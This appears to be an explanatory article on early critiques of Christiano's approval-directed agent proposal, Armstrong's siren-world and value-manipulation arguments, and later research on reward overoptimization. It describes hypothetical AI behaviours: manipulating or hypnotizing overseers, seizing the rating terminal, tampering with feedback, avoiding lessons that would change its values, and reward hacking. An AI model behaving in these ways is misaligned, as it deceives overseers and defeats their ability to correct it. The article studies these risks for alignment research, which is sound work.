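# Early critiques predicting that approval-maximizing AI agents would manipulate their overseers (2014–2018)

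## Christiano's 2014 proposal for an agent that does what its overseer would approve

An approval-directed agent is a proposed AI system that picks its actions by predicting how highly a particular person would rate each one. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want), described the design in an essay he posted online on 1 December 2014. Between then and 2018, a number of critics argued that a system selected for high ratings would win some of them by persuasion, concealment or deception. Christiano made some of these arguments himself. Several of them apply to any approval-maximizing agent, meaning any agent selected or trained to obtain high ratings. Such agents now include the chatbots that companies tune on human judgements of their answers.

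The design grew out of a worry about goal-directed agents, the subject of most writing on AI safety at the time. These agents measure how good each possible outcome is and choose the actions they predict will lead to the best one. If the designers get the measure slightly wrong, the agent has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction, which would lower its score. Christiano thought researchers had spent so long on making goals safe that they had neglected designs without goals. An early version of his essay is available as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a former website for explanatory writing on mathematics and AI. Later copies include two notes in which he changed his mind.

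### The decision rule

Christiano explains the rule with a human named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. Hugh is the overseer, the person whose ratings decide what the agent does, and he may have help from AI assistants. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating r(a), between 0 and 1, that Hugh would give each available action a if he understood the situation properly and thought about it for a few hours. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[r(a)].

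In this version, Hugh doesn't actually have to rate anything. Christiano announced the idea in *Recent AI safety work*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked how Arthur would differ from a computer emulation of Hugh. Christiano answered that Arthur predicts Hugh's approval but doesn't simulate him, just as a goal-directed agent doesn't simulate the universe. Predictions can be good or bad, so programmers could build a crude approval-directed agent right away and improve it later.

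Arthur's behavior depends heavily on how Hugh assigns ratings. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives despite the risk. Christiano suggests that Hugh should either judge the decision on what Arthur knew at the time or punish a collapse far more heavily than excess caution. If needless caution cost only 0.005, for example, staying put would score at least 0.995 and Arthur would stop at the bridge. The original failure involves no deception, since Arthur only does what a carelessly designed rating scheme rewards.

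### Rating actions instead of outcomes

A goal-directed chess program plays the moves that lead to a win, whereas Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when Hugh is wrong. Christiano accepted this apparent disadvantage because he thought people could judge actions but not outcomes.

He made this case most fully in a follow-up essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, which Taylor (2016) dates to 28 November 2015. Rating a whole future could mean evaluating billions of years of history and societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Nobody can do that without first becoming much wiser, through a process nobody can specify. Rating an action is easier, which Christiano illustrates with an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. For an approval-directed agent to choose correctly, the overseer only needs to work out which box is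 more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and time to think. The overseer doesn't need to find out where the diamond actually is.

The example holds only if the overseer has at least as much evidence as the AI. Supplying that evidence is a separate research problem, which Christiano called informed oversight.

In the same essay, Christiano borrows a case from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which an AI considers taking its user's brain apart to learn the user's preferences completely. A goal-directed agent needs a special provision to stop it, but an approval-directed agent only needs to predict that the user would object, which Christiano remarks does not take a genius. He treats an order to shut down the same way. If the user would rate shutting down highly, the agent shuts down, even if it calculates that it could be more useful by staying on.

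### The ceiling on quality and how to raise it

Arthur, the agent, takes only actions that look good to both itself and Hugh, its overseer. Christiano therefore put the quality of Arthur's decisions at the level of whichever of the two is less capable. For example, Arthur won't play a brilliant move if Hugh can't see why it is good.

Christiano suggested several ways to raise this ceiling. Because the ratings are hypothetical, the imagined Hugh can have much more time than the real one, as well as powerful computers, hindsight and a staff of assistants. He can also rate smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final move. A program can make billions of these choices a second, and if the imagined Hugh thinks hard about each one, the resulting player could be much smarter than he is.

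In a follow-up of 21 December 2014, Christiano defined the rating of an action as what Hugh would say if the system asked him about the action instead of taking it. While deciding, Hugh may consult another instance of Arthur, which he also oversees, again with Arthur's help. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can help to oversee the next. Christiano expected this process to converge correctly if the early overseers approved of handing over to stronger ones and could recognize real improvements. He gave no proof of this, and both conditions assume that Hugh's judgement remains sound despite the help he gets.

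Christiano acknowledged in the 2014 essay that long reflection also has drawbacks. If Hugh, the overseer, thinks for years or realizes that he is inside a thought experiment, he may stop caring about the real world or become convinced that he lives in a simulation. Christiano therefore preferred that Hugh think for something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, and wanted any move to a stronger overseer to happen in small steps.

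### Three claims that drew fire

Christiano wrote that approval-direction seems to "fail gracefully". If Hugh were apathetic and rated every proposal after a superficial look, he thought, Arthur would just behave lackadaisically, whereas a goal-directed agent with a comparably botched goal would pursue it aggressively. Hugh would soon notice the problem unless he had deliberately approved of actions that hid it. Arbital's later essay *Act based agents* similarly argues that even the vaguest model of human beings is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a retrospective on Christiano's programme, says the underlying intuition is that the agent would be honest with its supervisors because they would not want it to lie, but adds that this is harder than it sounds.

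These examples are persuasive about gross errors, but less so for an agent that compares a very large number of actions. This is because the actions a superficial Hugh ranked highest would then be the ones he most overrated at a quick look, and nothing guarantees that such actions would be harmless or easy to notice.

The second claim, the boldest in the essay, is that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments." Manipulation here means raising a rating by influencing the overseer's beliefs, judgement or values instead of by improving the action. Christiano made the claim about a version of Arthur that learns from examples. At each time step T, this Arthur keeps a model of approval[T](a), the rating for each possible action a, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any step, whenever he likes. Some of these ratings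 will be counterfactual, meaning that Hugh rates an action Arthur did not take, or rates an action as though it had not happened.

Christiano contrasts this with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent. AIXI chooses actions for the sake of the reward signal that follows them, so seizing control of the signal counts as a good action. Arthur instead compares the ratings it predicts for different actions, and is supposed to give an action no credit for changing the person who does the rating. Christiano weakens this contrast in a parenthesis, where he notes that Arthur's predictions depend partly on its predictions about itself, because what Hugh enters later depends on what Arthur does now. Readers on LessWrong focused on this gap, and Christiano answered them with a small calculation about a hacked overseer. In the original essay, he was already unwilling to use the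 version that learns from examples where the stakes were high.

Christiano also proposed making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate that calculation highly. Arthur has to calculate to predict Hugh's ratings, and if it picked each calculation because it helped to find highly rated actions, it would have a goal after all. Christiano argued that an agent with approval-directed internal steps would not try to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would give a low rating to the step "look for something I will misjudge". A program can't consult Hugh about moving a number from one register to another, so at its lowest level the agent follows simple rules of thumb, as a goal-directed agent also does.

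In the 2015 essay that Arbital reproduces, Christiano described two ways to design the agent. Let V(a) be the extent to which the overseer, on reflection, would consider a to be a good action. The agent can choose every internal step for its effect on V(a), where a is the action it finally takes. Or each internal decision i can have its own function Vᵢ, which ranks the possible steps by how good the overseer would think them. Only the second design offers the protection he described in 2014. He preferred it to the extent that it could be implemented, but warned that if the rules of thumb used to approximate the Vᵢ were too crude, the agent might in effect be maximizing V(a) anyway. In 2014 he had already called this probably the most important question to follow up, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

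### Concessions in the original essay

In his argument about internal steps, Christiano admitted that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval "might find those actions and take them." By his own account, then, an agent following the basic decision rule is open to this failure. His defence rests entirely on the version that applies approval to the agent's internal steps, which nobody knew how to build.

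Christiano also described how Arthur could come to deceive Hugh deliberately. If Hugh made a mistake in specifying the overseer, Arthur could end up choosing actions by the predicted approval of some other intelligent party. That party would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the error and fix it, ending that party's influence. Arthur would then have a motive to deceive Hugh from the start. Christiano didn't think this was likely, because a failed attempt to specify Hugh should produce nonsense more often than another mind as capable as Hugh's.

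He did list exceptions, mostly for the version that learns from examples. An outsider might get the chance to enter fraudulent ratings, and Arthur might begin to follow those ratings as soon as it expected them. In the worst case, Arthur's changed behaviour would itself give the outsider that chance.

### From predicted ratings to ratings as reward

The agent discussed so far predicts a rating that Hugh may never give. Christiano's later work also describes an agent that learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions and receives a numerical reward for what it does, and a training procedure adjusts it so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. The designer doesn't specify how the agent should choose its actions, and often can't tell after training how it does.

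In 2014 Christiano doubted that an approval-directed agent could come from a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and keeps the ones that behave well. He wrote that data on approval would be scarce and that the search would give no control over the agent's internal workings. An agent that earned approval in every test might also do something else later, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably maximize it. He withdrew this conclusion in one of two later notes. By then he thought that powerful black-box search could probably produce approval-directed agents, and that the priority was to handle that case or find out exactly what stood in the way. The note is undated, but in it he expected to finish a write-up by the end of 2016, so he presumably added it before then. In the other note he wrote that he now had in mind systems trained almost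 entirely by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network in small steps, and that learning from examples was the closest match in the original essay. The Arbital copy has neither note.

In Christiano's concrete proposal, also later than the 2014 essay, a learner produces an action whenever the system has to act. The system usually carries out the action, but occasionally it sends a description of it to a human operator instead. The operator scores the description between −1 and 1, with help from as many AI assistants as needed, and training pushes the learner towards actions that would score well if reviewed. A second learner is meant to help the operator find faults in the first one's proposals. Christiano had once included a slightly less intelligent "watchdog" program to screen whatever the operator read, but he dropped it after concluding that the smarter learners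 might find ways of communicating with it.

The operator scores a description before anything has happened, and this timing matters. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, using a design they built on Christiano's. Suppose an agent can either do honest work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. An ordinary learner is rated on the action it has just performed, so work gets 1, the button gets 10, and training teaches it to press the button. Their "decoupled" learner draws two actions independently, performs one and asks for a rating of the other. If it has pressed the button, work is rated 11 and the button 10. If it has worked, the ratings are 1 and 0. Work is rated 1 higher in both cases, so training favours work.

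More generally, if δ(s, a) is the true rating of action a in situation s and c is the amount by which tampering shifts the reported rating, the ordinary learner maximizes δ(s, a) + E[c | s, a], while the decoupled learner maximizes δ(s, a) alone. Both learners maximize only the next rating, so limiting an agent to one step does not by itself prevent tampering. Uesato and colleagues also compared the two in a simulated 3D environment, where the standard agents tampered with their feedback and the decoupled agents avoided tampering without much loss in task performance.

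This supports Christiano's reasoning about counterfactual ratings reasonably well, but the proof requires the tampering to shift every rating by the same amount, and according to the paper, many realistic forms of corruption do not. For example, an agent might persuade its overseer to favour one particular action. The experiments also used synthetic ratings, so there was no human to persuade. Researchers still work on one-step training on human approval. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about MONA, a method that uses such training to counter multi-step reward hacking.

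A person has to read about a proposed action even if the system never carries it out. In the 2015 essay, Christiano granted that training would shape the proposed actions so that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment", and that some safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker. In the concrete proposal, he wrote that if the learner lies to the operator, a rebuttal from another AI may repair the damage. But the damage may be irreparable if the learner threatens the operator, or compromises the computer so that it registers approval without any review. He thought it was unclear how well the scheme would work once the AI systems were much more intelligent than their users.

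### Ways to raise a rating without earning it

Suppose Arthur looks after Hugh's house and the roof leaks. Arthur exploits a rating error if he proposes a certain sealant because Hugh already rates it too highly. He manipulates Hugh if he describes a botched repair in a way that leads Hugh to believe it is sound. Altering the overseer is a further kind of manipulation, in which the agent changes the overseer's judgement or values so that the ratings rise. For example, Arthur might persuade Hugh over some weeks that a damp attic doesn't matter. Wireheading means interfering with the measurement instead of doing what it was meant to check. Arthur would be wireheading if he left the roof and Hugh alone and wrote 1s into the file that stores the ratings.

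Over-optimization occurs when a search for a high score on an imperfect measure goes so far that the true quality of the result falls. If Arthur compares ten repairs, the one Hugh would rate highest is probably decent, but if it compares ten billion, the winner may rank first only because Hugh is badly wrong about it.

Which of these an agent can use depends on how it gets its ratings. An agent that only predicts Hugh's opinion can exploit a rating error without meeting him. It has less to gain from the file of 1s, unless it learns from the file's contents. It can still find a description that would mislead or change the imagined Hugh during his hours of reflection. Christiano's claim that Arthur makes no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgements does not rule this out, because it is about the effects of actions that Arthur carries out. An agent that receives its ratings as reward can exploit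 all of these, since training reinforces a high number however it came about.

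## Armstrong, 2014–2015, on how a search for what people approve finds what deceives them

In April 2014, about eight months before Christiano's essay, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute warned that a search for approval will turn up deceptive options. His LessWrong post, *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014), grew partly out of an earlier idea of Christiano's, indirect normativity, which defines "good" through a hypothetical process of human judgement. Armstrong wrote about choosing between whole futures, but most of his reasoning also applies to an agent that chooses between actions.

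### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong starts by imagining a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil, but whose makers have confined it to one task. It designs possible futures and shows them to human inspectors, with a plan for reaching each one. If the inspectors approve of a future, it comes about exactly as planned. The AI must do all of this honestly, so it can choose only which futures to present. Armstrong thinks it will still design a siren world, a future that seems irresistible to the inspectors but conceals something hideous.

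Armstrong describes how he might fall for such a world himself. At first it looks complicated and a little frightening, with a hint of something that deserves a closer look. As he investigates, it seems to confirm ideas about a good life that he could never put into words, and every doubt leads to further confirmation. He believes he is learning about his own values, while the suffering in that world lies at a level of complexity that no human mind will reach.

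Careful inspection doesn't solve this. Armstrong's "inspection criteria" already include everything the inspectors might use, including their values, follow-up questions, summary statistics and any devious plan for finding out what is really going on. These criteria are much simpler than a universe, so a world can easily satisfy them and still contain horrors where the inspectors don't look. Adding stages of inspection doesn't help either. If one program summarizes each world, another checks it in more depth and a person briefly looks at it last, the winning world will be one that gets past all three.

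Armstrong then argues that nobody has to intend the deception. If an evil AI could design a siren world, that world is already one of the possible worlds, and a search through all of them will eventually reach it. He used the evil AI only to make it plausible that such worlds exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky later made a related point about maximizing over a user's answers, and Alex Turner made one about agents that optimize for a grader's verdict.

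Even when nobody intends to deceive the inspectors, the search finds marketing worlds, which are the best at looking good to them. In the comments, Armstrong distinguishes these from siren worlds, which are optimized to be bad and to hide it. A marketing world is optimized to appear good, and any badness is a by-product. To explain why it would be bad, he imagines two superintelligences. One looks after independently happy people and doesn't compel them. The other controls a population of puppets that can display any feeling on demand, well enough that a human observer can't tell. If the observer scores both worlds on a scale that both AIs know, the puppets will probably score higher, because happy people don't constantly display their happiness for a possible observer.

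### How wide a search is too wide

Armstrong believed that siren and marketing worlds are very rare, much rarer than worlds people would be glad to live in. In the comment thread he illustrated this by supposing that 1 world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and 1 in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. He suggested drawing 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds at random and taking the one that ranks highest. The table shows what other search sizes would give under the same assumptions.

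| Worlds drawn | Acceptable worlds expected | Siren or marketing worlds expected | What probably ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | An unacceptable world, for lack of anything better |
| 10¹⁰⁵ | 10⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ | An acceptable world |
| 10¹²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1 | A siren or marketing world, with a chance of about 63% |
| 10¹³⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰ | A siren or marketing world |

In the largest search, acceptable worlds still outnumber deceptive ones by 10²⁰ to 1, so someone who picked at random from the worlds that passed inspection would almost never get a deceptive one. But Armstrong assumes that deceptive worlds score higher than all others. A rule that picks the highest-rated world will therefore choose a deceptive one if the sample contains any, no matter how many acceptable worlds it also contains.

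His remedies all weaken that rule. One is satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough, for example by choosing at random among the acceptable worlds. A commenter suggested taking the first world that passes, and Armstrong added this to the post as an improvement on searching a fixed number of worlds. On his figures, the first world to pass is deceptive about once in 10²⁰ searches, regardless of the search's maximum length. He also considered limiting the options to the outcomes of 25 important yes-or-no decisions. The resulting 33 million or so futures are unlikely to include a marketing world, but at least one is probably acceptable because the decisions matter.

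Armstrong says it is absolutely crucial to that last proposal that none of the decisions bring about an AI that itself optimizes for passing the inspection. One commenter argued that an AI whose designers got its values slightly wrong might produce a world that looks like a siren or marketing world, and that such AIs are more likely than perfect ones. Deceptive worlds would then be common, and settling for "good enough" wouldn't avoid them. The gap between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹²⁰ is also an assumption. If deceptive worlds were as common as acceptable ones, any search wide enough to find an acceptable world would probably also find a deceptive one.

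Another reader thought the set-up too abstract, since nobody can look into other universes, and didn't see how anyone could be seduced by "a siren that can't sing to me". Armstrong answered that people may one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and approve or reject it, which would put them in a situation close to Hugh's.

Even when an agent like Arthur writes Hugh a short message, it chooses from more possibilities than the largest search in the table covers. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 characters made from the 26 letters and a space. No computer could try them all, but an agent with a good enough model of Hugh could work out what sort of message he rates highly and write one.

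Inspecting a possible future can also do damage before anyone makes a decision. A commenter imagined a future AI that only wants to make paperclips and foresees that people in the past will preview its world. It covers the Earth in billboards that argue persuasively for building it and explain how. Someone who previews that future to decide which shoe to lace first reads a billboard and follows the instructions. Christiano conceded a similar problem in 2015, that just viewing a proposed action might distort the overseer's judgement.

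### Whether the best-looking option has to be bad

Several commenters doubted that the top-rated world would be a bad one. The most careful of them wrote A for people's true preference for a world and B for the score used in the search. This commenter granted that A and B probably peak in different places, but that doesn't mean A is low where B peaks. Raising the minimum B excludes bad worlds as well as good ones. If A and B were unrelated among the remaining worlds, the top-scoring world would on average be as good as any other. If B is the best available estimate of A, the top-scoring world is still the best choice.

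Armstrong replied that resources are finite, so if A is apples and B is bananas, the world with the most bananas probably contains no apples.

This works, for example, when the true value of a 100-hectare farm is its apple area multiplied by its banana area, and an inspector counts only bananas. If all divisions of the land are equally likely, the farms that pass, those with at least 60 hectares of bananas, have an average value of about 1,467. The farm with the most bananas has no apples, so it is worth nothing. Armstrong is right here, and the commenter's two cases don't apply, because among the farms that pass, more bananas always means less value.

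But the things people want don't always compete. Another commenter pointed out that optimizing a car for speed and efficiency won't produce one shaped like a brick, even if nobody mentions aerodynamics. Similarly, a society with freedom, education and a fair distribution of wealth may tend to have low crime. Armstrong answered that a search for appearances will remove real liberty whenever doing so would improve the appearance of liberty. That is true, but it assumes that faking liberty scores better than providing it, which the puppet example makes seem likely but doesn't prove.

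A third commenter made an argument that may support Armstrong better than his own fruit example. Among ordinary worlds, seeming good and being good are correlated. As worlds approach perfection, real improvements get harder to find, while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy. At some point, fooling the judge becomes the easier way to gain more approval. The commenter added that the best-looking world might still be very good, though not as good as the best one.

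The careful objector also suggested that a hidden assumption could rescue the conclusion, namely that a world might have passed inspection only because its score was high. Armstrong's numbers make this a strong point. If a world ranks first because of an enormous rating error unrelated to its quality, it is no more likely to be acceptable than a world picked at random from the entire space, and all but 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ of those are unacceptable. The argument needs a few rating errors to be larger than any real difference in quality, but it doesn't need competition between apples and bananas. If the errors are all modest, a high score mostly reflects quality and the objectors are right. Nobody in the thread had evidence about which kind of error human judges make.

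Christiano had a different objection. He couldn't see why the search process should be more powerful than the evaluation process. He added that his own proposal had used brute-force search only to find formal descriptions of physics and human brains, never to find good worlds. Armstrong replied that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, whereas an excellent evaluator requires a solution to most of the alignment problem. Christiano answered that neither requires an AI if the whole process is hypothetical. The exchange ended there, but Christiano's later design follows the same reasoning by giving the imagined Hugh more time and help than the real one has.

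Armstrong later softened his position. A reader asked whether he now saw the post as a warning about naive optimization, with careful modeling of uncertainty about human preferences as the solution. He largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimizing might still be useful.

### Evidence from learned reward models

Researchers have since used language models to run a small version of Armstrong's search, called best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to a question, a reward model (a learned predictor of human ratings) scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Researchers can raise n and check whether the selected answers actually get better.

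Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known early measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for the truth, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimized answers against the smaller ones. They measured the amount of optimization by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true score roughly followed the formula

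d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain rises until d = α/2β and then shrinks, and at d = α/β it has gone. With reinforcement learning the formula was d(α − β log d), which also turns downwards eventually. Larger reward models and more training data generally gave better results.

Past the curve's peak, true quality falls as the proxy score rises, which counts against the most optimistic commenters. But moderate optimization produced better answers than none, and the decline was smooth. The curves don't look like a siren world, in which an extremely bad option suddenly ranks first.

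By 2025 researchers had turned to when the decline begins and how to prevent it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n sampling with an imperfect reward model can do well if n is chosen carefully but suffers from reward hacking when n is too large. They also designed an alternative that discounts high scores, and showed that its guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of samples grows. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found that the rise and fall in true quality is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among samples. They proposed hedging by tuning how strongly the selection favours the top score. Both remedies resemble Armstrong's advice to optimize less hard, but someone still has to estimate how unreliable the reward model is before deciding how much to limit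 the optimization.

All this is good evidence that a search can exploit rating errors even when no deceiver is involved. It is weaker evidence about Hugh, because a reward model is a fixed program that makes its own kinds of mistakes. Searching against one cannot show how a persuasive answer affects a person who spends hours thinking about it.

### An agent with a reason to steer its teachers

A siren world deceives a judge whose standards stay fixed during the search. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) considered agents that can influence those standards. These agents learn their values from programmers, other people or their surroundings. Learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values when it starts. If it can predict how a programmer will answer "Should I do this?", it can use its current values to decide whether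 to ask.

Armstrong lists ways in which a sufficiently advanced agent could get the answers it wants. It might choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use ambiguous words or leading questions. People often react differently to formally similar moral problems, such as pulling a lever to divert a train onto someone and pushing someone in front of it. The agent could ask about whichever version gives the answer it wants to generalize from. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and send itself the answers.

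His main example, "Cake or Death", is named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks two theories of what is right are equally likely to be correct. Under one, each cake it bakes is worth 1, and under the other, each death it causes is worth 1. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which theory is correct. If it doesn't ask, the expected value of baking the cake is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and that of causing the deaths is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it kills three people.

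Suppose first that the agent doesn't know what the answer will be. If it judges each future act by the values it will hold then, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. Under a slightly careless version of the formula, it judges those acts by today's even split instead. Asking then appears to be worth only 1, so the agent refuses to learn the answer.

The corrected agent can still gain by avoiding or seeking confirmation of an answer it has already worked out. Suppose it knows from earlier evidence that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split between valuing cake and valuing death, and causes three deaths, worth 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask, which Armstrong compares to plausible deniability. If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would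 scheme to get someone to confirm "cake" and would give up some utility to do so.

The obvious repair is to require that an agent which can predict its future values should hold them already. In Armstrong's notation, C(u) means that u is the correct set of values, and no action a may change the expected probability of this:

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

He calls the rule "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that expects to hear "cake" would already value only cake, so silence would gain it nothing. But the rule lets some cases through. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which option it can produce three of, and expects to hear that the right option is whichever is harder. Hearing this would reduce its expected score from 1.5 to 1, although cake and death remain equally likely to be right. To remove the incentive to avoid such news, the rule has to hold given any fact h:

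E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies this, and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

### The indifferent agent

He offered a rougher design that he could specify. The agent pursues one set of values, u, until it receives a signal to switch to another, v. At that moment its overall score changes from u to

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

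plus a constant from earlier switches. The subtracted term is what the agent expects to achieve under v after switching, and the added term is what it would have expected under u if the switch had failed. To give that second term a meaning, the signal passes through a random process with a minute chance of blocking it.

Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps u and 4 if it switches to v. After the switch, its expected score is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10. If it first manipulates its teachers into giving it an easier v, worth 9, its expected score is still 9 − 9 + 10 = 10. The agent therefore gains nothing by manipulating its teachers or preventing the switch. Armstrong proved this in general for bounded values, and showed that the agent fully pursues u before the switch and v afterwards.

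The design has drawbacks, some of which Armstrong acknowledged. The agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its present values. It has no incentive to learn, and may let the mechanism that updates its values decay, or may build other agents without one. The proof that it is indifferent to what it learns also covers only actions that leave u unchanged. The agent will still mislead a teacher if doing so helps with its current task, distorting what it learns as a side effect. Armstrong called the design a partial solution and regarded getting the agent to end up with human-friendly values as a much bigger problem.

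The incentive Armstrong described in 2015 has a different cause from over-optimization. Over-optimization requires a wide search and a fallible judge, but the searcher needs no values or plans of its own. The agent in "Cake or Death" chooses between asking and not asking, and the answer it avoids is correct, so a better judge or a narrower search would do little to remove the incentive. Conversely, an indifferent agent could still pick an action that Hugh badly overrates.

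Christiano's Arthur is supposed to give an action no credit for changing Hugh, so it should be less exposed to the incentive to steer its teachers than to over-optimization. But an agent that maximizes its ratings over many steps has a reason to make Hugh easier to please. Armstrong's case is slightly different because his agent steers its lessons to serve the values it already has, but both agents gain by influencing the person who is supposed to correct them.

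In 2014, Armstrong expected a search for approval to select options that look wonderful and may be terrible, because it picks whatever scores highest on imperfect criteria. He described the builder of his first siren world as superintelligent but didn't say at what level of capability the problem would begin without such a builder, and his search sizes were only illustrations. In 2015, he expected agents to avoid, seek out or rig the lessons that would change their values, because they would judge those lessons by their existing values. To do this, an agent must be able to predict what its teachers will say, and the cruder forms of rigging require a good model of the teachers themselves. He gave no date for either development and didn't say how capable an agent would have to be to succeed against people watching for it.

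## The 2014 LessWrong exchange on whether a persuasive argument could earn the top rating

In 2014, LessWrong readers commenting on Christiano's announcement of his proposal asked whether its approval-directed agent, Arthur, would also have a reason to manipulate its overseer, Hugh. They described ways Arthur might get a top rating by doing so. Christiano had written that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh. He defended this claim for several rounds, worked through a case in which Arthur might hack Hugh, and ended up relying mainly on other safeguards.

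### Hypnotizing the imagined Hugh

One commenter asked why Arthur wouldn't present a simulated Hugh with whatever stimulus made him give the highest rating, even if it worked by hypnosis or brainwashing. The commenter didn't believe making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed would help, since each level of the agent could solve the problem for the level above but would then have the same problem itself.

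Christiano replied that this goes wrong only if there is a goal-directed level beneath the lowest approval-directed one. Suppose Arthur is choosing pictures for a report to Hugh. A subroutine that picks pictures for their effect on the rating may find a hypnotic one. In Christiano's design, Hugh would presumably reject a search for such a picture.

A neural network that learns from Hugh's ratings may still have a goal-directed level underneath, because training adjusts it towards higher ratings and nobody asks Hugh to approve each adjustment. Christiano also doubted this part of the design, and wrote later in the thread that his largest concern was whether approval-directed behaviour at the low level would lead to approval-directed behaviour at the high level. He thought this might be more brittle than building a goal-directed agent out of goal-directed parts.

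Another commenter imagined Arthur arguing in a circle. Arthur convinces Hugh that an action is fine because Hugh would approve of the method that chose it, and that the method is fine because Hugh would approve of the action. Rating more levels doesn't help if Hugh's trust in each level depends on his trust in another.

### AIXI with a horizon of one step

The longest exchange began when a commenter compared Arthur to AIXI, the ideal reward-maximizer that Christiano had used as a contrast. At each step, AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed (which no real computer could do), gives simpler explanations more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon. With a horizon of a million steps, AIXI might spend the first thousand gaining control of its reward signal, because the extra reward over the remaining steps would outweigh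 any it lost in the meantime. With a horizon of one, it is a one-step agent, which maximizes only its next reward.

The commenter thought the version of Arthur that learns from examples looked a lot like AIXI with a horizon of one. This Arthur might learn that any action gets a rating of 1 if it seizes the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings and then enters a 1.

Christiano agreed that one-step AIXI would behave badly in some ways and that his learning version would share these faults. But he found a one-step agent much less frightening than one that can plan ahead, because a one-step agent tries to take over only if it can succeed within a single step.

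The commenter answered that the length of a step depends on the model Arthur has learned, which may not be the one its designers intended. For example, an action could start a network attack and immediately cut the connection to Hugh's terminal. Because no rating arrives, Arthur may treat the step as unfinished. The attack could then spend months capturing the terminal and entering a perfect score, all within one step, and Arthur's model would count that score as the rating for the original action.

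Christiano's remedy was to make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. For example, if Arthur controls a machine by sending it a string of bits, each bit can count as an action. Christiano admitted that using Arthur to evaluate entire plans would bring the problem back, but he thought the problem would be easier in that case because people could watch the plan unfold and take other precautions.

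Small actions are harder to judge, however. A different commenter pointed out that Hugh doesn't approve of actions in isolation. If Arthur says it wants to move its foot a little to the left, Hugh could think about this for hours and learn nothing, even if the movement is the first step in walking across the room to release a "nanovirus". Christiano agreed that Hugh has to reason about how an action serves his goals, and said that Arthur would learn to predict those judgements. His scheme therefore needs actions that are too small to contain an attack but large enough for Hugh to see their purpose. Nobody in the thread showed that such a size exists for a very capable agent.

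### The defence from counterfactual ratings

The commenter who had brought up AIXI asked whether it was too strong to say that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh. If Arthur discovered a flaw in human psychology that would make the next rater give it full marks, wouldn't Arthur use it?

Christiano thought his description was basically fair. Arthur's decision determines which action a is rated in approval[T](a), the rating of action a at step T, and may also change how Hugh rates actions in general. One-step AIXI takes both effects into account, but Arthur considers only the choice of a. For this to work, Hugh must supply counterfactual ratings for actions Arthur did not take.

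He illustrated this with an action X that makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, and an action Y that Hugh always rates 0.1 higher than X. Suppose Hugh would normally give X 0.5 and Y 0.6. One-step AIXI does X because it expects a rating of 0.7 for X, which includes the increase X causes, and only 0.6 for Y. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same state, which are 0.5 and 0.6 if Hugh is in his normal state and 0.7 and 0.8 if he is in his generous one. Arthur therefore does Y in either case.

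Christiano allowed that Hugh might approve of being manipulated, but thought that the main danger now came from outsiders who might displace him.

### The hacked overseer in numbers

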